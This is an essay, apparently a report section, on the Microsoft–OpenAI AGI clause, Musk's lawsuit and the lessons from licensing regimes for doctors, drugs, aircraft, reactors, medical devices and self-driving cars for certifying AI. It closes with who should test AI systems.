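The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the deal, so as a shareholder it would have recovered about $540 million of that $2 billion, leaving it with a loss of nearly $1.5 billion before tax. OpenAI's other shareholders therefore still had a reason to want an early verdict, while Microsoft had a reason to want a late one.

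The announcement was imprecise about when the terms would end. Microsoft's exclusivity would last until AGI, and the revenue share until the panel verified AGI. A limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology applied until OpenAI declared AGI. Months could separate these events. The contract may have been more precise, but the companies did not publish it.

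Microsoft and OpenAI also published nothing that would let an outsider judge the panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not naming the members, the criteria or even the definition of AGI. They also never announced a test, a right of appeal or a standard of proof. The standard of proof alone could have decided the result for a borderline system. The announcement mentions no way for Microsoft or the panel to open a case. If OpenAI had kept quiet about a very capable system, perhaps to avoid regulators, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

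Neither chief executive seemed to value the AGI label. Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had been dismissive in February of companies awarding themselves AGI milestones. In a joint podcast about the deal, they made clear that they had no shared definition of the term.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own arrangement still stood. It said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The companies still did not reveal the definition, so readers could not tell whether it was the 2019 wording, the $100 billion figure or something else.

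### Dates instead of a verdict

Two months later the condition no longer applied. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, published on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, but the total was now capped. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of sales. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and it stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

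The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect "as far as I can tell", and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reached the same conclusion. Greg Brockman confirmed this in September.

| Terms | Known definition of AGI | Who would decide | What a verdict would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | An autonomous system that outperforms people at most valuable work | OpenAI's board, reportedly | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
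| 2023 agreement | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, reportedly | OpenAI's board, reportedly | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing, on the announced terms |

The companies gave only general reasons for the change, such as simplicity, flexibility and predictability, so any more specific motive is a guess. One possible motive involves Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon, and the April terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's expected sale of shares to the public may also have mattered. Investors can value a payment that ends in 2030 far more easily than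 one that ends when an unnamed panel agrees that AGI has been achieved. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the companies had found AGI impossible to define. They might have given up a workable clause to get other things they wanted.

### Musk asks a court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, sued the company in early 2024. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence". If Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and GPT-4 was AGI, OpenAI had no right to license GPT-4 to Microsoft.

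Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months later with a broader request. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reproduces part of the complaint, in which he first asked the court to declare the licence void. If the court found the licence valid, he wanted it to rule that GPT-4, two of its successors and OpenAI's other "next generation" models were AGI. That last group had no clear boundary, which would make it hard for a court to know which models to assess.

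His evidence was thin. The original complaint made the claim about GPT-4 "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client believes something but cannot confirm it first-hand. According to an account that Siegler quotes, the complaint relied on a paper by Microsoft's own researchers, who had seen "sparks" of AGI in the model. Early signs of general intelligence are not the same as having it. The complaint also said that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person, and The Decoder responded that the model had done badly on GAIA, a benchmark that tests reasoning. GPT-4 later scored 27% under the psychometric definition. It would have had even more trouble meeting the contract's definition, since it mostly just responded to prompts.

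OpenAI also used the term loosely in court. In its April 2025 countersuit, it described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans" (OpenAI, 2025). That description leaves out autonomy and the range of work, so a chess program would satisfy it. The sentence was only background about the company's mission, but an opposing lawyer could have used it against OpenAI.

The case ended without anyone having to choose a definition of AGI. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it immediately (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*).

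Even a longer trial might not have addressed GPT-4. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* describes the remaining issues as whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken their promises to him. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle because whether he had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer.

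### Could a court have decided?

A court probably could have decided whether GPT-4 was AGI under the contract without settling what intelligence is. Judges often interpret vague contract terms, including promises to make "reasonable efforts". They would have asked what OpenAI and Microsoft meant in 2019, read the drafts and emails, and heard from experts.

Musk faced an additional obstacle because he was suing over a licence between OpenAI and Microsoft. Huang wrote in *What The Court Will Actually Scrutinize in Elon Musk v. OpenAI* that it was a big question whether private individuals can sue a non-profit for abandoning its mission, and that Musk had to show he had been harmed. Microsoft could have sued over its own contract much more easily.

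Headlines about a ruling might have overstated what it established. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and the error-cost rule supports that 50% threshold only if a false alarm and a miss do equal harm. Musk also had the burden of proof, so a judge who found the evidence evenly balanced would have ruled against him. Newspapers would then have reported that GPT-4 was not AGI, when the judge had found only that Musk had not proved it was.

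A court might also have declined to reweigh the evidence, because when a contract gives a decision to a board or an expert panel, judges usually check only that the decision was honest and followed the agreed procedure. After October 2025, the important choices would therefore have been those made in the panel's unpublished rules.

Courts are also slow. Musk's case took more than two years and ended without an answer, and by then OpenAI had long since replaced GPT-4. Delay matters less in a dispute about money, because a judge can order one company to repay the other afterwards, but it would matter a great deal if the verdict were supposed to trigger a safety inspection.

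### A threshold with money attached

The two companies kept replacing a hard question with an easier one. They first asked whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work, and later, reportedly, whether it could earn $100 billion. The final agreement has only dates and a cap that an accountant can check. That is sensible in a private contract, where the parties can define a word however they like. Aguilera Briones distinguishes such contractual triggers from definitions that try to describe something, because the triggers confer rights by fiat. The public may hear that two large companies have agreed on AGI and mistake their bargain for a scientific finding.

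The case is no evidence about how well an expert panel would work. The arrangement lasted one day short of six months, and as far as is publicly known, OpenAI never submitted a declaration and the panel never ruled. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the panel had any members. Neither its creation nor its disappearance shows whether experts could have agreed on a test or a verdict.

GPT-6 Astra would have been a difficult first case for the expert panel. If the October terms had still applied in September 2026, OpenAI could have followed Brockman's remark about Astra with a formal declaration and asked the panel to end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Each company would surely have cited the ARC-AGI-3 score that suited it, and the panel would have had to choose between them with billions of dollars at stake. Under the April terms, Brockman could give his personal opinion without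 affecting the payments.

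## What do other licensing regimes show?

The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft announced produced no verdict to learn from. Governments have been licensing health professionals and certifying passenger aircraft for much longer, and some of their mistakes have been deadly.

### A doctor needs more than an exam

A US medical licence allows a person to practise medicine in one state. The American Medical Association says every state requires proof of education, training and a passed licensing exam, and USMLE's *The Path to Licensure* also presents the exam as one step towards a licence. Students usually take the first two parts of the exam before graduating and the third during residency, the years of supervised work after medical school, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Licensure*. Many states limit the number of attempts and require candidates who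 keep failing to get more training. State boards also consider a candidate's physical, mental and moral fitness.

Doctors pay for their licensing exam and licence. Once they are licensed, the medical board investigates complaints against them and can suspend them, and each hospital decides which procedures they may perform there.

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Nori and colleagues reported that GPT-4 beat the pass mark by more than 20 points on practice questions for the written medical licensing exam. A student with that score would still need years of supervised training before treating patients alone. During those years, supervisors can observe things a written exam can't test, such as whether a tired trainee asks for help.

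Meeting every licensing condition doesn't guarantee safe practice either. Christopher Duntsch had a medical degree, a completed residency and a Texas licence when he began operating on spines in Dallas in 2011. Two of his patients died and dozens suffered serious injuries. One hospital let him resign without reporting him to the national database of disciplined doctors, and he operated elsewhere until the state board suspended him in June 2013. Colleagues had seen the problem, but his next employer didn't learn of it in time. The same could easily happen with software if one hospital dropped a bad model without reporting it and another installed it a month later.

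### Licensing software as if it were a doctor

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether it is time to license medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* explains that device clearance suits newer systems badly because one company may build the underlying model, another adapt it and a third add plug-ins, with nobody clearly accountable for the result.

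The proposed licence follows the stages of a medical career. A model would first take a test for each job it was meant to do, then work under supervision in accredited health systems, as a resident does. Its licence would list the functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each year the developer would rerun updated tests and report clinical results. A licensing board could put the model on probation or withdraw its licence. The board would also keep a public list of disciplined models; a similar list of doctors might have stopped a surgeon like Duntsch sooner. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for a restricted or high-risk system, but the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy in low-risk work.

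According to Penn LDI, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed the idea, especially for systems that set their own goals and carry out plans without supervision.

This would be a much narrower licence than a doctor's. A model licensed to read X-rays would not be allowed to prescribe, however well it had done on a general medical exam. A narrow licence seems wise because a good test result leaves a lot unexamined. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested general-purpose models on retinal photographs and noted that the models might do worse in a clinic, where less skilled staff may take the pictures. The study also did not check the other requirements for an autonomous medical device, such as a quality-management system.

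### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can already agree to relax a rule for a particular AI product for a limited time, provided the agency that regulates the industry also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose system renews prescriptions.

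Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promises not to enforce certain rules, including those on unlicensed practice, against this one activity for 12 months. This is not a licence in the medical sense, and the agreement states that it is not an endorsement. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without permission. Injured patients can still sue, and federal law still applies, although KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

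To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity, photographs her old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system checks a national prescription database, then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, and Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the system.

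Human supervision shrinks in stages. In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. One, run by the company Nolla Health, lets software write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
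| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Mark for moving to the next stage | None in the agreement | 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a patient who should not get the drug at all. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes Nolla's pass marks. They are a clear improvement on the Doctronic agreement, which names what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no passing score.

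The samples are small. Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. Becker's reports a stricter rule, in which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the signed agreement counts patients across the whole system. Nolla's rule about hard stops is also weaker than it sounds. If 10 of its first 100 patients should be refused and the software catches all 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

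Doctronic's early results are mixed. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during its first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If those rates held in the second stage, about 65 of the next 1,000 patients would get a renewal that a doctor later disagreed with. The risk may be modest, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rates the disagreements the office had received as minor to moderate at worst. About three months into the pilot, the office knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, and outside testers had found ways to exploit the system. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

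Human prescribers might not reach 95% either. According to slides that Utah's AI office showed the medical board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*), doctors agree with Doctronic's system about as often as they agree with one another. Renewing prescriptions and treating acne are different tasks, so Nolla's doctors may agree more often. But if two doctors agree only 90% of the time, the software would have to predict the reviewer's opinion better than a colleague could to reach 95%.

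Utah's Medical Licensing Board tried to stop the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter saying that refills were a task for licensed practitioners and that nobody had consulted the board. Its chair, Alan Smith, had said at a meeting the month before that he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the board is advisory and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good defence of the pilot's first stage, but the board was worried about the later stages.

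Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) describes a profession resisting affordable care. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a visit to a dermatologist, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla met the licensing board before its approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Utah is considering several permanent arrangements. One is a licence like a physician's, under which the FDA would evaluate the system's training and the state would supervise a "digital residency".

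### Drugs

The FDA approves a drug for a named use, at a stated dose, in a stated group of patients. The manufacturer has to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works, and show that it is safe enough for that use. The manufacturer runs and pays for the trials, usually in three phases. The first gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people to look for obvious harm, the second to up to a few hundred patients, and the third to between 300 and 3,000, often comparing it with a placebo. The FDA's own scientists then examine the data. The company pays the FDA a fee for this review, now more than $4 million for a typical new drug.

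Trials of this size miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of seeing no deaths from it. Once ten million people have taken the drug, it will have killed about a thousand. Doctors and companies therefore report side effects after approval, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw the drug. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that 32% later had a significant safety problem, although manufacturers withdrew only three.

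The painkiller Vioxx was a serious failure of this system. The FDA approved it in 1999, and a trial published in 2000 showed warning signs. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because another trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

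Strict approval also has drawbacks. After Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, the number of new drugs fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more by missing out on treatments than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. Others have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and colleagues, proposes a US agency for AI that borrows the FDA's approach. Developers could build any system but would need certification before deploying it, and riskier systems would face stricter checks. However, it would be hard to limit a system to the use it was approved for. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, and Radley and colleagues (2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label in this way, most with little or no scientific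 support. A chatbot approved for drafting letters would be even easier to use for other purposes.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, then each aircraft built to it. Each possible failure that would destroy the aircraft must have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators started from the historical record, in which large aircraft had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one in ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this severity and divided the one-in-ten-million rate equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

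Confirming that number by flying would take three billion hours without a failure under the rule of three, or about 340,000 years in one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software doesn't wear out like a sensor, so instead of assigning it a failure rate, regulators require its makers to trace each part of the program to a written requirement and test it, with more demanding checks where a fault could kill people. A neural network can't be traced this way because its billions of numbers don't each have a written requirement.

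The calculation is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor at a time. The company assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, which made relying on a single sensor acceptable. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

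The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Manufacturers' employees have long acted on the agency's behalf, because they know the design and the agency lacks the staff. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme. A US House committee reported in 2020 that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, which he considered catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

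The FAA also failed after it had approved the 737 MAX. Its analysts estimated after the first crash that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Congress reformed delegation in December 2020 but kept it. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it and assign its own advisers to them. The law also restricts delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave, and it penalises managers who interfere with those employees' work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. In 2025 the FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegated authority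 for three years.

The danger seems to have come from the combination of commercial pressure and an overseer that couldn't check the important assumptions for itself. Delegation alone can't explain the crashes, because the FAA relied on it throughout the decades when flying became extremely safe.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the construction and operation of each reactor, and the people in its control room. The law requires adequate protection of the public. A 1986 policy adds that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a typical neighbour's existing risk of being killed promptly in an accident. The applicant prepares the safety analysis and pays the NRC by the hour to review it. NRC inspectors then work at the plant full-time.

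Critics say the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped the industry from building. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the agency to reform and setting an 18-month deadline for deciding on new reactor applications. According to the order, 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Those two, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

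Regulation probably explains only part of this. In the 1970s, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and companies were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident brought stricter rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, attributed over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. At Vogtle, most of the delay came after the NRC issued the licences.

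No member of the public is known to have died from radiation at an American commercial reactor, but utilities that didn't build reactors often burned coal. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 0.05 from nuclear. If strict licensing stopped even a modest number of reactors from being built, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented. Nobody blames a regulator by name for those deaths, and an AI regulator would face the same temptation to ignore the harm done by refusing approval.

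Even a strict agency sometimes relaxes its demands. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was ready to order the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year and check for cracks, but it let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

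### Certifiers paid by the manufacturer

A European manufacturer of a risky medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a government has authorised to check products against EU law. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had a certificate from the German company TÜV Rheinland. It submitted documents describing medical silicone, then filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial kind. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2006, always with notice, and never examined the implants or the purchasing records, which could have revealed the fraud. French health inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

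The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that the law had not generally required certifiers of medical devices to make surprise visits, test devices or look at business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. French appeal courts still found the certifier TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU rules now require certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit every five years. The rules also gave certifiers so much more to check that queues formed, and in 2023 legislators postponed the deadlines for many existing devices.

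Auditors' reports do seem to be affected when the manufacturer pays for the audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

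The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) favours a market of private AI certifiers, checked by accreditation bodies. It also argues that governments must first decide what certification is for, because technical standards often leave unclear whether the aim is safety, efficiency or profit. The advice is sound, but following it would not have exposed PIP. The aim of the European rules was already clear, and TÜV Rheinland had official authorisation.

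### Cars without drivers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This wording resembles the careless driving test that British courts have long applied to human drivers. The government will authorise each vehicle for particular places and conditions, and a named company will be responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat will not be to blame for the vehicle's mistakes while it drives itself. Developers will provide much of the safety evidence and pay fees, and officials will be able to investigate incidents and suspend authorisations. The government aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the system has no track record yet.

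The standard is easy to understand but hard to measure. Crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so nobody knows exactly how often a careful and competent driver crashes. Even a comparison with ordinary drivers requires a very long test distance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed no more often than American drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 275 million figure follows from the rule of three.

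California issues permits for autonomous vehicles without giving their software a state driving test. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and operating commercially, and a second agency decides whether the vehicles may carry paying passengers. The company pays a fee, shows that it can cover $5 million of damages, says where and in what conditions the vehicle will operate, and certifies that it has tested the vehicle for those places and conditions. Companies testing vehicles must report collisions within ten days.

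On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of not showing officials the whole video at first, which Cruise disputed. Cruise later admitted giving federal officials a false report that left out the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California's system let officials take the cars off the road immediately, but they depended on Cruise to tell them what its cars had done.

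### Do occupational licences improve quality?

Economists have studied licensing mostly in ordinary jobs, and their results are discouraging. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) found that 29% of American workers needed a licence and that having one was associated with about 18% higher pay, which could reflect greater skill or less competition. A 2015 White House report reviewed 12 studies of stricter licensing, only two of which found that quality improved.

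*Consumer Protection in an Online World*, by Farronato and colleagues, examined an American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. Stricter licensing came with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. However, customers are poor judges of some dangers. They would probably not notice an electrician's unsafe wiring, for example, and would give him five stars if he was friendly.

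The evidence from medicine is mixed. Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied early American laws on midwives and found that requiring a licence reduced deaths of mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives at the time had little formal training, so even a basic requirement could help. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) studied modern rules restricting what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor, and found that tighter rules raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16% and had no detectable effect on infant deaths. This gives some support to Reason's suspicion of the doctors in Utah, but nurse practitioners are trained people, and their record is no evidence that software can prescribe safely.

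Members of a profession often control its licensing board, and they gain when it keeps others out. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of dentists told beauticians and other non-dentists to stop offering cheap teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervised it. A board of engineers from the largest AI companies would have a similar interest in requiring tests that a start-up couldn't afford.

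The evidence suggests that licensing helps most when incompetence is common, the harm is serious and customers can't detect the problem themselves. Some uses of AI fit that description well, but awarding a model the title of AGI does not, because a mistaken title rarely injures anyone.

### Does any regime certify a general trait?

In each of these regimes, the applicant pays most of the cost of producing the evidence. The regimes differ much more in the standard they set and in who checks whether the applicant meets it.

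| Regime | What it approves | Standard | Where the evidence comes from | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors | A person | Exam, training and fitness | Examiners and supervisors | Duntsch |
| US drugs | A drug for a named use | Substantial evidence from trials | Manufacturer's trials, reviewed by the FDA | Vioxx |
| US aircraft | A design, then each aircraft | One in a billion per hour for the worst failures | Manufacturer, partly acting for the FAA | 737 MAX |
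| US reactors | A plant and its operators | Adequate protection | Applicant's analysis, reviewed by the NRC | Davis-Besse |
| EU devices | A product and its maker's quality system | Safety and performance rules | Manufacturer, checked by a certifier it pays | PIP |
| UK automated vehicles | A vehicle in stated conditions | Careful and competent driver | Developer and officials | Not yet in force |
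| California automated vehicles | A company's operation in stated conditions | Company certifies it has tested the vehicle | Company | Cruise |

Governments mostly certify products for a defined use and against a known harm, rather than for a general trait. Licences for people can be much broader. In most American states, a psychiatrist's medical licence would legally allow her to remove an appendix, though hospitals and insurers would stop her. A driving test lasts less than an hour, yet the licence covers motorways, snow and cities that the new driver has never visited.

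Those licences can be broad because examiners assume abilities they never test. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can recognise a child in a Halloween costume, since almost anyone who can pass the test can do that too. Examiners can therefore assume general intelligence without certifying it. That assumption fails for a model as uneven as GPT-5, so passing a human exam is weaker evidence of a machine's abilities than of a person's.

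Moral fitness, which medical boards consider, comes closer to a general trait. American lawyers must meet a similar requirement of good moral character. In *Konigsberg v. State Bar of California* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled for an applicant whom the bar had rejected after he refused to answer questions about communism. It warned that such a vague requirement could become a dangerous tool for arbitrary and discriminatory refusals. An official who could refuse a certificate because an AI system wasn't "general" enough would have much the same freedom to make arbitrary decisions.

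Licensing regimes don't deal only with known harms. Drug regulators, for example, collect reports of side effects because they don't know in advance which ones will appear. Certifying a general trait may still be possible without a precedent, since regulators licensed the first nuclear reactors without one. But supporters of an AGI certificate can't rely on these regimes to justify it, and would have to explain what injury the certificate would prevent.

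Several practices could transfer to AI without any ruling on general intelligence. Utah's pilot programs already increase an AI's independence in stages, as medicine does with trainees, although they need larger samples and published pass marks. The PIP case is a strong reason for certifiers to arrive unannounced and choose for themselves what to examine. Reports of failures should go to every customer, and officials should be able to get the logs so that they don't have to rely on the company's summary, as California did with Cruise.

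Other methods depend on facts about people or machinery that don't hold for AI. Models change too often for a licence that lasts for years, as a doctor's can. An aircraft can carry a second sensor in case the first fails, but a second copy of a model adds little protection because it shares the first one's errors. A faulty model could be much easier to withdraw than a breast implant if it runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can switch off every copy at once. If the developer has let people download the model, a recall may be impossible.

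## Who should run the test?

When governments approve drugs or aircraft, the applicant supplies most of the evidence and an outsider checks it. AI has few established outside checkers. In the autumn of 2026, companies, officials and researchers were still arguing over who the checkers should be, what they should be allowed to see inside a company and who should pay them.

Aguilera Briones's DAF-AGI method scores each definition of AGI and also includes a governance audit, which offers a way to compare the candidates. The audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal against the verdict, and who may change the definition. Aguilera Briones doesn't score the answers and warns that an interest in a result doesn't make the result false. A developer that tests its own system may well reach the right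 verdict, but outsiders are unlikely to accept it as certification.

A certifier also has practical work to do, so the list needs a few additions. These seven questions apply to every candidate:

- Does it gain or lose from the result?
- Can it see enough of the system?
- Does it have the expertise to test it?
- Who pays, and can they stop paying if they dislike the verdict?
- Does the verdict have legal force?
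- Can anyone appeal?
- Do the people affected have a say in the standard?

Who should run the test is partly a question of national control. Suppose Portugal required an inspection of any AGI and copied its definition from the OpenAI Charter. Portuguese officials would then be applying an American company's wording, and might have little say if others changed how they interpreted it. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's ability to contest, certify and revise a threshold, even one that somebody else wrote. A country can have this sovereignty with a borrowed definition, provided it can audit the definition, take part in revising it, apply it locally and drop it. Having a ministry or a favoured local company run the test isn't enough, because either could abuse the definition as easily as a foreign laboratory could.

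The United States has shown how quickly a government can change its terms. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the old term's legal meaning for now, so it probably covers an ordinary spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition. Only Congress can put that definition into law, but a country that had copied the American term would still have to decide whether to adopt the change.

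### The developer

A developer has the best access to its model and usually the most expertise. It can test the model during training, with help from the engineers who built it. Developers already judge both the ability and the safety of their models, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

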